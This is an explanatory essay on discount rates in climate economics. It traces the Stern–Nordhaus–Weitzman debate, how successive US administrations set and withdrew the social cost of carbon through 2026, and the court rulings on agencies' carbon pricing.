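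Stern's team argued that applying δ in climate policy was largely discrimination by date of birth. At δ = 2 percent, a person born in 1972 counts for twice as much as one born in 2007 with the same income. People may be impatient about their own consumption, but that does not obviously justify discounting someone else's life. The team added that a high δ lets every generation leave the problem to the next, which has the same reason to delay.

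They also doubted that markets could provide the discount rate. British 50-year inflation-protected government bonds were yielding about half a percent, while some private investments returned 15 or 20 percent. Governments also used different rates, with Britain requiring public projects to earn 3.5 percent and the United States 7 percent. No market existed in which a generation could act together to reveal what it would pay to protect people a century or more away.

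One of Stern's critics supplied some of the best evidence for this last complaint. Weitzman notes that American Treasury bills had historically returned about 1 percent a year after inflation and shares about 7 percent. Which of them applies to climate policy depends on how closely the benefits of cutting emissions move with the rest of the economy, which he measures by a number β. If damage is always a fixed share of output at a given temperature, as most models assume, β is 1 and the rate is 7 percent. But much of the damage will fall on farming, coasts and natural landscapes, whose fortunes may have little to do with progress in computing or medicine. At β = 0.5, the rate for a payoff in 100 years drops to 1.7 percent:

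0.5 × e^(−0.07 × 100) + 0.5 × e^(−0.01 × 100) ≈ 0.184 ≈ e^(−0.017 × 100)

In Weitzman's example, an economist can take every rate from the market and still end up near Stern's 1.4 percent, because of an assumption about β that most readers of these models would not know was there. Weitzman did not defend 0.5 as the right value of β. Market data may narrow the choice of discount rate, but much of it still depends on the modeller's judgment.

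### Stern's reply on risk

Dietz and colleagues objected that critics had treated the Review's results as a product of discounting alone, when they depended on taking both ethics and risk seriously. To show this they ran PAGE2002 four ways. "Critic's ethics" in the table means δ = 1.5 percent and η = 2, and "Stern's ethics" means δ = 0.1 percent and η = 1. The percentages are permanent losses of consumption:

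| | Best guesses only | Full range of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's ethics | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Stern's ethics | 3.5% | 10.9% |

Neither change alone raises the loss from 0.6 to 10.9 percent, which supports the team's claim that the two work together. The gravest risks lie far in the future, so a planner who discounts heavily gives them little weight. But the table also supports the critics, because changing the ethics makes the larger difference whichever change comes first. Switching to Stern's ethics multiplies the loss by about six when the model ignores uncertainty and by ten when it includes it. Including uncertainty multiplies the loss by about two with the critic's ethics and by three with Stern's.

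The team also argued that it is a basic mistake to begin with a discount rate when the policy might change the path of the whole economy. The usual method fixes the discount rate first, assuming that the economy will grow at some rate g whatever policy is chosen. But severe climate change could slow or reverse growth, which would leave future people poorer and make the chosen discount rate too high.

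How much η matters depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. The team varied γ, the power to which the model raises temperature when it calculates damage. Doubling the warming makes damage four times as large at γ = 2 and eight times as large at γ = 3. Raising η from 1 to 2 reduced the estimated loss from 10.4 to 3.3 percent at γ = 2, but only from 33.3 to 29.1 percent at γ = 3. A higher η discounts the losses of rich descendants more heavily, but it also gives more weight to scenarios in which climate change makes them poor. At γ = 3, the second effect offsets most of the first. A middle case, with η = 1.5 and γ = 2.5, gave a loss of 10 percent, close to the Review's main result.

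A reader could accept Dasgupta's higher η and still reach Stern's figure by assuming worse damage. Whether this makes the result robust is debatable. Weitzman had read the Review's earlier sensitivity tests as evidence that it was not robust, since higher discount rates overturned its strongest conclusions. The later table shows that changes to two disputed assumptions can offset each other, which is reassuring only to people who think both changes are justified.

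Weitzman nevertheless thought Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. He put the probability of warming above 6°C within a century at about 3 percent, but economists have no experience of such warming and cannot estimate well how likely or how harmful it would be. When a modeller has to infer the average and the spread of future growth from limited data, the probability of extreme outcomes stays higher than in a standard bell curve. In Weitzman's simplified model, the expected value of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption then becomes infinite, and no ordinary discount rate can make it finite. He concluded that climate policy was mainly a question of how much insurance to buy against catastrophe. He thought the Review had built a reasonable fear of disaster into its calculation without saying so, by choosing very low values of δ and η, when it should have argued from that fear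 directly.

Nordhaus made a similar suggestion to anyone tempted to apply a low δ to climate policy and a normal one to everything else. If the aim is to keep warming below a dangerous level, a government could openly adopt that limit, which would be cheaper and easier to understand than lowering the discount rate to reach it.

### Policy as "hostage" to a few numbers

Stern's team did not want the argument to depend on δ and η. They complained that the critics' focus on modelling made policy "hostage to choosing the values of highly aggregated and simplified parameters". Only one of the 13 chapters in the first half of the Review dealt with integrated assessment models of damage. The team had already explained in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007) that the main case rested on separate studies of physical effects such as sea-level rise and extreme weather. Readers could judge whether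 avoiding these effects was worth about 1 percent of output without first adding up harms to food, water and health in dollars.

Dietz and colleagues compared the models to those used in trade policy. Most economists who favour free trade rely more on general principles and the experience of many countries than on computer models that calculate the exact gain. Dietz and colleagues still found formal models useful for testing how a change in a value judgment affects the result, but they thought it dangerous to base policy mainly on the output.

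Weitzman was not persuaded. A reader can accept that floods and droughts are terrible and still not know whether to spend 1 percent of output on preventing them, or 3 percent, or nothing for another decade. He wrote that nobody could analyze and judge Stern's advice without a common framework for adding up costs and benefits. His objection seems stronger because the Review's best-known result, the loss of 5 to 20 percent, came from the chapter that Stern's team later asked people not to rely on.

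### How critics found the assumption

Weitzman wrote that the choice of discount rate was the largest uncertainty in climate economics, a "little secret" known to insiders but not appreciated by economists in general. The large models tended to obscure it. A reader of the Review could find its values of δ and η, but could not easily tell how much of its damage estimate of 5 to 20 percent came from them.

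The Review's own model, PAGE, was so complex that tracing the effect through it was difficult. Nordhaus judged it "virtually impossible for mortals" outside the group to understand the results in detail, since they would have to take the model apart and examine each economic and scientific judgment behind it. He also pointed out that no independent experts had examined the methods before publication. So he used DICE instead, a small, well-documented model with the same general structure as the Review's analysis. He changed only the discounting parameters and left the climate, damage and technology equations alone, so he could attribute the change in the carbon price to discounting.

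Nordhaus put the program and its documentation on his website, so other people could check the work, alter the model or try their own scenarios. In Resources for the Future's *Remembering William Nordhaus, with Robert Stavins*, recorded after Nordhaus died on 30 October 2026, the economist Robert Stavins recalls that the code had been available from the beginning, which was "extremely unusual, if not unique" at the time. Weitzman reproduced the main disagreement with only two periods and one line of algebra.

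Testing an assumption in a substitute model shows only its effect in that model. The carbon price from Nordhaus's second run differed from the Review's by a factor of two, which shows how far apart the models were. Stern's team, who had PAGE2002 set up, were the ones who showed how discounting and risk combined in the original analysis. They published that comparison in 2007, after critics had already settled on discounting as the explanation.

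### What surveys of experts found

Weitzman's 6 percent was a guess at what most economists would consider reasonable. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked more than 200 experts what rate they recommended for discounting long-term public projects. The median answer was 2 percent a year, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. They were asked about a risk-free rate, so the median is not strictly comparable with returns on shares, but it is much closer to Stern's 1.4 percent than to Weitzman's 6.

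The experts agreed less about how to arrive at a discount rate. Their median δ was 0.5 percent, between Stern's value and Nordhaus's, and most did not derive their recommended rate from the simple Ramsey formula. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to philosophers and gave the result in their title, *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*.

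## How US administrations changed the carbon cost, 2009 to 2026

US agencies began to price carbon dioxide routinely after a federal appeals court ruled against the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2008. The court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily when it set fuel-economy standards without putting a dollar value on the carbon dioxide emissions they would prevent. Agencies then picked their own figures, which ranged from $0 to $159 per ton of carbon dioxide, according to *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. In one rule, the Department of Transportation used both $2 a ton for damage inside the United States and $33 a ton for damage worldwide.

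In 2009 the Obama administration convened the Interagency Working Group to give all agencies a common price. The table shows the official prices since then, per metric ton of carbon dioxide:

| Published | Price | Dollar year | Emission year | Discount rates | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, interim | $5, $10, $19, $33, $55 | 2006 | 2007 | 3% and 5% | Worldwide |
| 2010 | $7, $26, $42 | 2007 | 2020 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | Worldwide |
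| 2013 | $12, $43, $65 | 2007 | 2020 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2017 to 2020 | $7, $1 | 2018 | 2020 | 3%, 7% | US only |
| 2021, interim | $14, $51, $76 | 2020 | 2020 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2023, EPA only | $120, $190, $340 | 2020 | 2020 | 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% (near-term) | Worldwide |
| 2025 | None | | | | |

The group also published a fourth price, for unusually severe damage at a 3 percent discount rate. For a ton emitted in 2020, this price was $81 as published in 2010, $129 in 2013 and $152 in 2021.

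### The 2010 estimates and the 2013 update

The working group took its 2009 prices from published studies. Its central figure of $19 was the midpoint between $5, at a discount rate of about 5 percent, and $33, at about 3 percent. For the *Technical Support Document* (2010) of the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, government staff ran three integrated assessment models themselves: DICE, PAGE and FUND. They gave all three models the same range of climate sensitivities, five scenarios for growth and emissions, and three discount rates. They averaged the results over models and scenarios, but not over discount rates, because they found no consensus on the right rate. For a ton emitted in 2010, the prices were $5 at 5 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent, in 2007 dollars.

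The discount rate was easy to see because it headed each column of prices. Readers had to turn to a later table to find how much the three models' estimates differed.

Existing guidance limited the group's choice of discount rates. Since 2003, the White House budget office had told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent in cost-benefit analysis, under its Circular A-4. The 3 percent rate, suited to rules that mainly affect consumption, approximates what savers had earned on long-term government debt. The 7 percent rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital and suits rules that mainly displace investment. The circular also allowed agencies to test a lower rate when a rule would affect future generations.

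The group kept 3 percent as its central rate and left out 7 percent because the models express damage as lost consumption. It included 5 percent, roughly the after-tax return on risky investments, in case climate damage rises and falls with the market. For its low rate, the group started from 3 percent and adjusted for uncertainty about future interest rates. Two statistical estimates of the adjusted rate, 2.2 and 2.8 percent, averaged 2.5 percent. The group also offered this rate as a partial response to ethical objections to rates of 3 percent or more. It thought ethical arguments could support rates from 1.4 to 3.1 percent, but found the low end, Stern's rate, difficult to justify.

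Counting damage worldwide was a larger break with past practice. Circular A-4 requires an analysis of domestic effects and makes analysis of international effects optional. The group argued that a ton emitted in the United States does harm everywhere, and that the United States cannot prevent climate change unless other countries also cut emissions. For agencies that wanted a domestic figure, it suggested 7 to 23 percent of the global value. The low end came from FUND, and the high end was the US share of world output. The group called these values "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative".

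In May 2013 the interagency working group raised the central price for a ton emitted in 2020 from $26 to $43. It kept the same discount rates and scope but reran all three models, whose builders had released new versions. In comments to the White House budget office, the consultancy Synapse Energy attributed the increase largely to a higher value for catastrophic damage in PAGE. Technical corrections in 2015 lowered the price to $42.

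### From $50 to between $1 and $7

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. His executive order told agencies to follow the 2003 circular when choosing discount rates and weighing domestic against international effects. The EPA then calculated new estimates using the same three models, climate sensitivities and scenarios as before, so the new estimates reflected no new evidence about the climate or the economy.

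GAO compared the old and new prices for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2018 dollars. With the discount rate held at 3 percent, the price fell from $50 to $7, the top of the new range. The $43 drop therefore came entirely from counting only domestic damage. Raising the rate to 7 percent lowered the price by another $6, to $1.

It would be easy to conclude from this that the discount rate hardly mattered. But the dollar amounts depend on which change comes first. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Repeal of the Clean Power Plan* (2019) gives worldwide prices at both rates and the US share of each, which is enough to fill in all four combinations. These are for a ton emitted in 2025, in 2016 dollars:

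| | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide damage | $53 | $6 |
| US damage only | about $7 | about $1 |

Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent or counting only US damage would each have brought the price down to $6 or $7. If the rate changes first, it removes $47 and the narrower scope removes only about $5 more. The two changes are close in proportional terms, since the higher rate divides the price by six to nine and the narrower scope divides it by five to seven. Each effect also depends partly on the other change, because the US share of the damage is 14 percent at a 3 percent rate and 19 percent at 7 percent.

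The EPA applied these prices to its replacement for the Clean Power Plan. The climate benefits in 2025 came to $590 million when it counted worldwide damage at a 3 percent discount rate, but the same emission cuts were worth about $13 million when it counted only US damage at 7 percent. The EPA published the worldwide figures in an appendix, along with results at 2.5 percent. It acknowledged there that the range of discount rates partly reflects "different policy or value judgements". Other agencies disclosed less. In a 2018 fuel economy proposal, NHTSA tested other discount rates but not worldwide damage.

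The case for counting only domestic climate damages was that a government answers to its own residents. The EPA's analysis argued that a country can regulate only those residents, who have agreed to a common set of rules. In comments on the original Clean Power Plan, Texas regulators had complained that counting worldwide benefits made the plan look worthwhile when it might bring no net gain to the United States. Montana's utility regulator had added that other large emitters had promised little in return, so Americans would pay for benefits to free riders.

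Kingdon and Rennert, of the research institute Resources for the Future, replied that the domestic price ignored damage that spreads between regions and the way other countries respond to US policy. For example, the models did not capture how drought abroad could affect Americans through migration. Canada, which had adopted the working group's prices, used a similar argument for its own worldwide figure. If every country counted only the harm within its borders, much of the harm from each ton would go uncounted.

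Texas officials had asked the EPA to show results at a 7 percent discount rate because the circular called for them. Kingdon and Rennert objected that this rate did not fit the output of the models. Budget office staff told GAO that the circular let agencies use other rates if they explained why, and let them report international effects in addition to the main domestic results. The administration therefore had more latitude than an instruction to follow the circular suggests.

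### Back to $51

President Biden re-established the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases in January 2021. A month later, its *Technical Support Document* (2021) set the interim central price at $51. The group had adjusted its 2016 estimates for inflation, so the $51 is the same estimate as the $50 in GAO's comparison, in 2020 dollars instead of 2018 dollars. Since the $7 figure also used a 3 percent discount rate, the increase from $7 to $51 came from counting worldwide damage again, apart from a little inflation.

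The central price had been $21 when the group published its first full estimates in 2010, so it might seem that officials had come to take climate damage more than twice as seriously. The rise has three parts:

- Moving from a ton emitted in 2010 to one emitted in 2020 raised the price from $21 to $26, because the models assume that a later ton does more harm.
- Newer versions of the models raised it from $26 to $42.
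- Inflation between 2007 and 2020 raised it from $42 to $51.

The central discount rate was 3 percent throughout.

### From $51 to $190

The White House budget office rewrote Circular A-4 in November 2023, for the first time in 20 years. It lowered the default discount rate from 3 to 2 percent, citing newer data. It also dropped the 7 percent rate in favor of the "shadow price of capital", a method that converts lost investment into lost consumption before discounting. Agencies did not have to apply the new circular to most final rules until 2025.

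A month later the EPA published its own estimate of $190, using a near-term discount rate of 2 percent. This did not replace the working group's figure of $51 across the government, so for a while there were two official estimates, and it was unclear whether agencies other than the EPA would use the higher one.

Both prices count worldwide damage, so scope had no part in the increase. The remaining causes are the discount rate and the models. There is no official price that changes only one of them, since the working group published nothing at 2 percent and the EPA published nothing at 3 percent. But both gave a price at 2.5 percent, which allows a rough split:

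| Step | Price | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Working group, 3% | $51 | |
| Working group, 2.5% | $76 | $25 |
| EPA, 2.5% | $120 | $44 |
| EPA, 2% | $190 | $70 |

By this route, the lower discount rate added $95 of the $139 increase, or 68 percent, and the newer evidence and models added the other $44. The middle step also includes a change in discounting method, from the working group's constant rates to EPA rates that vary with economic growth.

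As with the 2017 prices, the share of the increase attributed to the discount rate depends on the order in which the changes are made. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent multiplied the price by about 2.3 in the GIVE model of Rennert and colleagues, one of the EPA's three sources for damages. If the same factor applied to the old price of $51, the lower rate would account for a little under half of the increase if changed first and more than three-quarters if changed last. The EPA's critics could fairly attribute much of the increase to discounting, though the EPA could fairly reply that the price would have risen even at the old rate.

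Matsushima and Sarinsky (2023), in *Analytical Clarity*, recalculated the net benefits of three proposed rules to see what the two revisions would do together. They work at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, which had campaigned for the lower rate. Their results for NHTSA's fuel-economy proposal were, in billions of 2021 dollars:

| | Other effects at 3% | Other effects at 2% |
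|---|---|---|
| Working group's carbon price | $46.5 | $54.0 |
| EPA's 2023 carbon price | $179.1 | $186.6 |

This calculation uses a discount rate twice. Modellers use one to produce the carbon price, and agencies then use one to discount a rule's fuel savings and equipment costs. Lowering the rate for these non-carbon effects adds only $7.5 billion. The new carbon price adds about $133 billion, much of it because the price was calculated at a lower rate. The $179.1 billion in the column headed "3%" therefore relies on a carbon price calculated at 2 percent.

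The new values also increased the strictest fuel-economy standard's advantage over the proposed standard from $4.5 billion to about $171 billion.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the EPA's choice of a single central price in a comment on the second Trump administration's proposal to repeal Biden's power plant rule. It noted that the rule's claimed benefits had depended on a price of about $220 a ton, in 2019 dollars, based on worldwide damage and a 2 percent discount rate. It wrote that agencies conventionally test a range of rates and that a regulation's domestic costs should be weighed against its domestic benefits. The previous two administrations had also disagreed about scope and discounting.

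### The order to stop pricing emissions

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and disbanded the working group a second time. Executive Order 14154 described the social cost of carbon as marked by "logical deficiencies" and "politicization", and directed the EPA to consider removing it from federal decisions. Later that month, Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and restored the 2003 version, which set discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

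The Trump administration lowered the carbon cost in 2017, but in 2025 it told agencies to avoid using one wherever the law allowed. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued the instructions in memo M-25-27 of 5 May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. If case law obliges them to estimate the tons emitted, they should still not put a money value on those tons. If an appeals court rules that a statute does require a money value, they should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow the ruling in other cases. Clark expected the occasions for a money value to be "few to none".

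Clark justified this by citing uncertainty, and gave eight examples. They begin with whether and how far human activity is changing the climate, then cover the economic effects of warming, future growth, population and technology. The last is "What appropriate discount rates to use." He argued that a dollar figure built on so many unknowns would mislead the public and lead agencies to weigh a highly uncertain benefit against measurable costs.

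The working group's own results are evidence for this view. For a ton emitted in 2010, the average price ran from −$2.70 in one FUND scenario at 5 percent to $65.50 in one PAGE scenario at 2.5 percent. The negative figure means that an extra ton did slightly more good than harm in that scenario. The group wrote that any attempt to price climate damage would "raise serious questions of science, economics, and ethics". The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, a briefing for members of Congress, reports that there is no consensus on the discount rate and that current markets do not reveal one that applies between generations.

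The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, judged the newer GIVE model "Not Ready for Prime Time" in *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model*. It also objected to the Obama administration's use of its own social cost of carbon estimates as an additional justification for regulating emissions.

The main difficulty with Clark's position is that leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit table produces the same total as setting it to zero. Zero is also an estimate, and it is lower than any central price that either party's officials had published since 2009. When a price of $1 is published, readers can learn that it assumes a 7 percent discount rate and counts only domestic damage, but an empty row gives them no assumptions to check.

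The first Trump administration had taken a different view of uncertainty. In its 2019 analysis, the EPA wrote that economic analysis can be valuable even when the results are uncertain, as long as officials acknowledge the uncertainty. It applied the same principle to costs, estimating what its rule would cost the industry through 2037 even though electricity demand, gas prices and power companies' plans were all hard to predict.

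Clark might reply that 2037 is much closer than 2300. This has some merit for the discount rate. The present value of $100 due in ten years is $74 at 3 percent and $51 at 7 percent, so an analyst who is unsure of the rate still has a usable estimate. For $100 due in a century, the values are $5.20 and 12 cents. But doubt about the discount rate is a reason to publish several prices, as the working group did, and it does not make zero more likely to be right than the others. Trump's order also weakens the objection, because it specifies the 2003 circular's rates for the few cases where an agency must produce a price.

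### The position in late 2026

The EPA applied the policy within weeks, when it proposed in June 2025 to repeal the Biden administration's carbon limits for power plants. Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that the accompanying analysis put no dollar value on the climate damage from the repeal and focused on the economic benefits.

A larger repeal followed on 18 February 2026. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. It also repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks, going back to model year 2012. The EPA concluded that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change, and stated that none of its legal grounds relied on the cost-benefit analysis.

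The EPA did discuss the size of the climate effect, but in terms of temperature and sea level. It argued that regulation was futile because eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would change both by less than the margin of error in measuring them globally. The social cost of carbon is meant to account for such effects, which are small at any one place and time but reach billions of people over centuries. A billion tons of carbon dioxide would barely change the temperature, but would do between $1 billion and $190 billion of damage at the official prices of the previous decade.

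Opponents had until 20 April 2026 to challenge the EPA's repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Because the EPA based the repeal mainly on its reading of the statute, judges can rule on it without deciding what a ton of carbon dioxide costs or at what rate to discount the damage.

The discount rate still matters in other federal analyses. The EPA's COBRA tool estimates the health and economic benefits of cleaner air, and its question-and-answer page had pointed users to a default rate of 2 percent. On 30 September 2025 the agency edited the page, told staff to use 3 and 7 percent, and removed a link to the 2023 guidance. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), which monitors changes to federal websites, found the edit by comparing versions of the page. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the software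 still defaulted to 2 percent, so staff had to enter the other rates by hand.

The edit followed from a public executive order. But users who didn't reread the instructions would have got results at the old rate, while those who followed the new instructions would have found a smaller benefit from the same reduction in pollution. EDGI also points out that federal law requires peer review of the budget office's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Nearly ten months after Trump ordered the return to the 2003 circular, the administration had not asked for any.

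The federal withdrawal does not bind the states. In 2020, GAO found that California, Minnesota and New York were using carbon prices based largely on the working group's estimates, three years after Trump first withdrew them. Minnesota quoted its price per short ton, so its figure is about 9 percent lower than the equivalent price per metric ton. Officials in Texas and Montana told GAO that they used no carbon price and thought the federal one overstated the benefits of cutting emissions.

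Some states have written the social cost of carbon into law. The Virginia Clean Economy Act of 2020 requires utilities to include it in applications to build power plants. The state's utility regulator must consider it, using a value the regulator determines itself.

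## Who could challenge the number: courts, comment periods and reviewers

Each administration could change the social cost of carbon, but its agencies had to justify the figure when they used it in a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and gives reasons for the final version. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion".

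The Supreme Court spelled out this test in 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. An agency has to examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to its choice. It fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to count as expert judgment. Judges look only at the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot supply new ones in court.

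An agency can pass this test with a number that the judges would not have picked. Someone who wants a discount rate of 2 percent has to show that the agency explained its choice of 3 percent badly, which is harder than showing that 2 percent is reasonable.

### Leaving the price out

An agency was easiest to challenge when it put no price on carbon. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit reviewed fuel-economy standards for light trucks of model years 2008 to 2011. NHTSA had received more than 45,000 comments on its proposal, and several suggested a carbon price. The Natural Resources Defense Council suggested $8 to $26.50 per ton of carbon dioxide. Environmental Defense and the Union of Concerned Scientists recommended at least $50 per ton of carbon, or $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide, based on 28 peer-reviewed studies. A National Academy of Sciences committee,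 whose work NHTSA relied on elsewhere in its analysis, had also used $50 per ton of carbon.

NHTSA answered that published estimates varied too widely to use, and left the benefit out. At oral argument its lawyer conceded that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon, about 80 cents per ton of carbon dioxide. The agency still insisted that it had given the emissions no value, rather than a value of zero, but the judges wrote that they failed to see the difference.

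They also noted that NHTSA had put prices on other uncertain effects, including noise, congestion and energy security. Omitting a price for carbon could have changed the standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists had calculated that a price of $50 per ton of carbon would raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. NHTSA's standards rose by only 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011.

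The judges ordered NHTSA to include a price but did not say which one. Their discussion of carbon mentions discount rates only in figures from commenters, such as Environmental Defense's estimate of $19.7 billion in benefits by 2020 at a 3 percent rate. The agency could choose any price, at any discount rate, that it could justify.

Six years later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2014) applied similar reasoning in *High Country Conservation Advocates v. Forest Service*. Environmental groups had challenged decisions that let Arch Coal explore for coal in a roadless area of national forest. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to disclose the effects of such decisions. The agencies' draft statement had priced the mine's methane emissions at $6.9 million, using the working group's central value of $21 per ton of carbon dioxide.

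Then an economist at the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) warned by email that such values were "still controversial". Published estimates ran from $5 to more than $800 a ton, so a year of the mine's emissions might cost anywhere from $6 million to $984 million. The agencies removed the carbon cost from the final statement but kept the economic benefits, which they put at about $1.1 billion. They wrote that no standard method for measuring climate impacts was available.

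The judge found this arbitrary because a method existed and the agencies had used it in their own draft. They had prepared "half of a cost-benefit analysis" and then relied on the benefits to approve the project. He accepted that they might have had good reasons for leaving out the carbon price, but they had given none. He did not examine the discount rate, although it accounts for part of the spread that worried the economist. The $5 figure was the working group's price at a 5 percent rate.

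An agency that loses in court because it gave inadequate reasons can try again with better ones. In September 2014 the court vacated three approvals, according to Climate Case Chart's *High Country Conservation Advocates v. United States Forest Service*. Four years later, challengers were back in the same court to contest a new approval, as Judge Brimmer (2018) recorded in *Advocates v. U.S. Forest Serv*.

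Opponents of memo M-25-27 could cite both decisions against a rule that puts a dollar value on its costs but not on climate damage. Their case would be weaker if the agency could show that its statute does not allow it to consider climate damage.

### Which damage to count

Industry had less success attacking a carbon price that an agency did use. In *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States* (2016), a refrigerator manufacturer and two trade associations challenged the Department of Energy's efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. The US Chamber of Commerce had complained in a letter to the department that the government had not disclosed who worked on the carbon price, that nobody had peer-reviewed the models' inputs, and that the damage functions were arbitrary.

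The department replied in general terms, acknowledging the estimates' limitations, citing letters from supporters, and pointing to the working group's 2010 report on the discount rates. The judges noted that it had not answered the Chamber's specific points, but they found the reply sufficient. They interpreted the duty to give reasons much more leniently than the court had in NHTSA's case in 2008.

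They also let the department compare worldwide climate benefits with costs inside the United States. Carbon dioxide emitted in one country affects the climate everywhere, and the challengers had not identified any foreign costs that the department left out.

The judges did review one discount rate, though not the one used to calculate the carbon price. The Energy Department had discounted future energy savings for the businesses that would buy the refrigerators, using a rate based on what those businesses pay for capital. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, had urged it to base the rate on the risks of refrigerators in particular. The department explained why it used a company-wide figure, and the judges accepted the explanation. The D.C. Circuit (1985) had already devoted part of a decision on efficiency standards to the department's use of a 10 percent real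 rate. Courts can therefore review a discount rate when a challenger raises it in a suitable case.

The first Trump administration's domestic-only prices fared worse than the worldwide ones. In 2018 BLM repealed most of a 2016 rule that limited venting, flaring and leaking of natural gas on public and tribal land. Its 2016 analysis had valued ten years of methane reductions at $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion. For the repeal, BLM switched to an "interim domestic" price, which cut the value of the lost reductions to between $66 million and $259 million.

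BLM reported that the repeal would bring net benefits of $720 million to $1.08 billion. If it had used the 2016 methane value and kept its other figures the same, it would have reported a net loss of roughly $500 million or more.

NRDC's *Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Roll Back Methane Rule* reports that California, New Mexico and a coalition of nearly 20 conservation and tribal citizen groups sued over the rollback. In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the interim price "riddled with flaws". BLM had produced it in months, without public comment or peer review. The price it replaced had gone through years of both. The interim price left out harm to the 8 million US citizens living abroad, to American companies' foreign assets, and to the United States itself through trade and migration. BLM had admitted that the interim price might understate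 the American share of the damage.

BLM argued that President Trump's 2017 order had withdrawn the older estimates. Gonzalez Rogers answered that withdrawing the documents could not erase the scientific and economic facts behind them. She vacated the repeal and ordered the 2016 rule reinstated after 90 days.

Industry advocates complained that the judge had substituted her own judgment for the agency's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court's Ruling Against Trump Elevates Debate on Climate Metric*. The complaint had some merit, since Circular A-4 requires a domestic analysis and makes a worldwide one optional. But the Bureau of Land Management had undermined its claim to deference by arguing that climate damage was outside its expertise.

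The decision also addressed how early an agency must let outsiders see its numbers. BLM had justified the repeal partly with a spreadsheet about low-producing wells, which it handed over only after the citizen groups asked for it, too late for them to comment. Gonzalez Rogers held that an agency cannot base a proposed rule on a factual conclusion and supply the evidence later.

The judge rejected the methane price because of its scope and the way BLM had produced it. She did not rule on the discount rate, although the 2017 order had also steered agencies toward rates of 3 and 7 percent. The 7 percent rate lowered the carbon price about as much as the narrower scope did.

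The discount rate probably survived because the working group had explained its choice at length and published prices at three different rates, which made the choice hard to attack under a test of reasoning. The mistakes NHTSA made in 2006 and BLM made in 2018 were easier to prove. NHTSA had left out a benefit that it admitted was real, and BLM had replaced a reviewed estimate with an unreviewed one.

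### Suing over the estimate itself

Under President Biden, Republican-led states sued over the executive order that revived the working group and over the group's interim estimates, without waiting for a regulation. Ten states led by Louisiana filed one suit in April 2021, and Missouri led another.

Of these cases, only Louisiana's suit produced an order that dealt with the discount rate in the carbon price. In February 2022 a federal district judge issued an injunction that the states had drafted. It barred agencies from relying on the working group's estimates, and from using any other estimate that counted worldwide damage or did not use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. An appeals court suspended the injunction less than five weeks later, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

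If the injunction had survived, it would have turned Circular A-4's discount rates into a fixed rule, although the Fifth Circuit noted in *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2023) that the circular does not bind agencies.

The appeals judges dismissed the case without deciding whether the discount rates were reasonable. They found that the states lacked standing because they could show no concrete injury, the same ground that had defeated Missouri's suit six months earlier. The harms the states feared depended on a "chain of hypotheticals" about future rules.

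Louisiana and its allies offered two examples of harm, one involving federal air-quality plans and the other oil and gas leases. In both, the agencies had said that their decisions did not rest on the estimates. For a lease sale in Utah, BLM had calculated the climate cost "for informational purposes only". An agency that publishes an estimate alongside a decision but does not rely on it therefore gives challengers little to sue over.

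Challengers to a specific project can establish standing much more easily. In the *High Country* case, Arch Coal argued that the environmental groups could not challenge the climate analysis because their injury, the loss of a place for recreation, was unrelated to global warming. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado disagreed. It reasoned that bulldozers in the forest would injure the groups and that a ruling in their favor would stop the bulldozers. The groups did not also have to trace their injury to the particular error in the analysis.

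The states could still object when an agency used the estimates in a rule. In June 2021 guidance, the White House regulatory office told agencies to respond to any significant comments on the estimates. A serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can also make the rule it supports unlawful. A comment letter published by the Utah Attorney General's Office (2023) objected that the cost-benefit analysis for an NHTSA fuel-economy proposal focused largely on the social cost of greenhouse gases.

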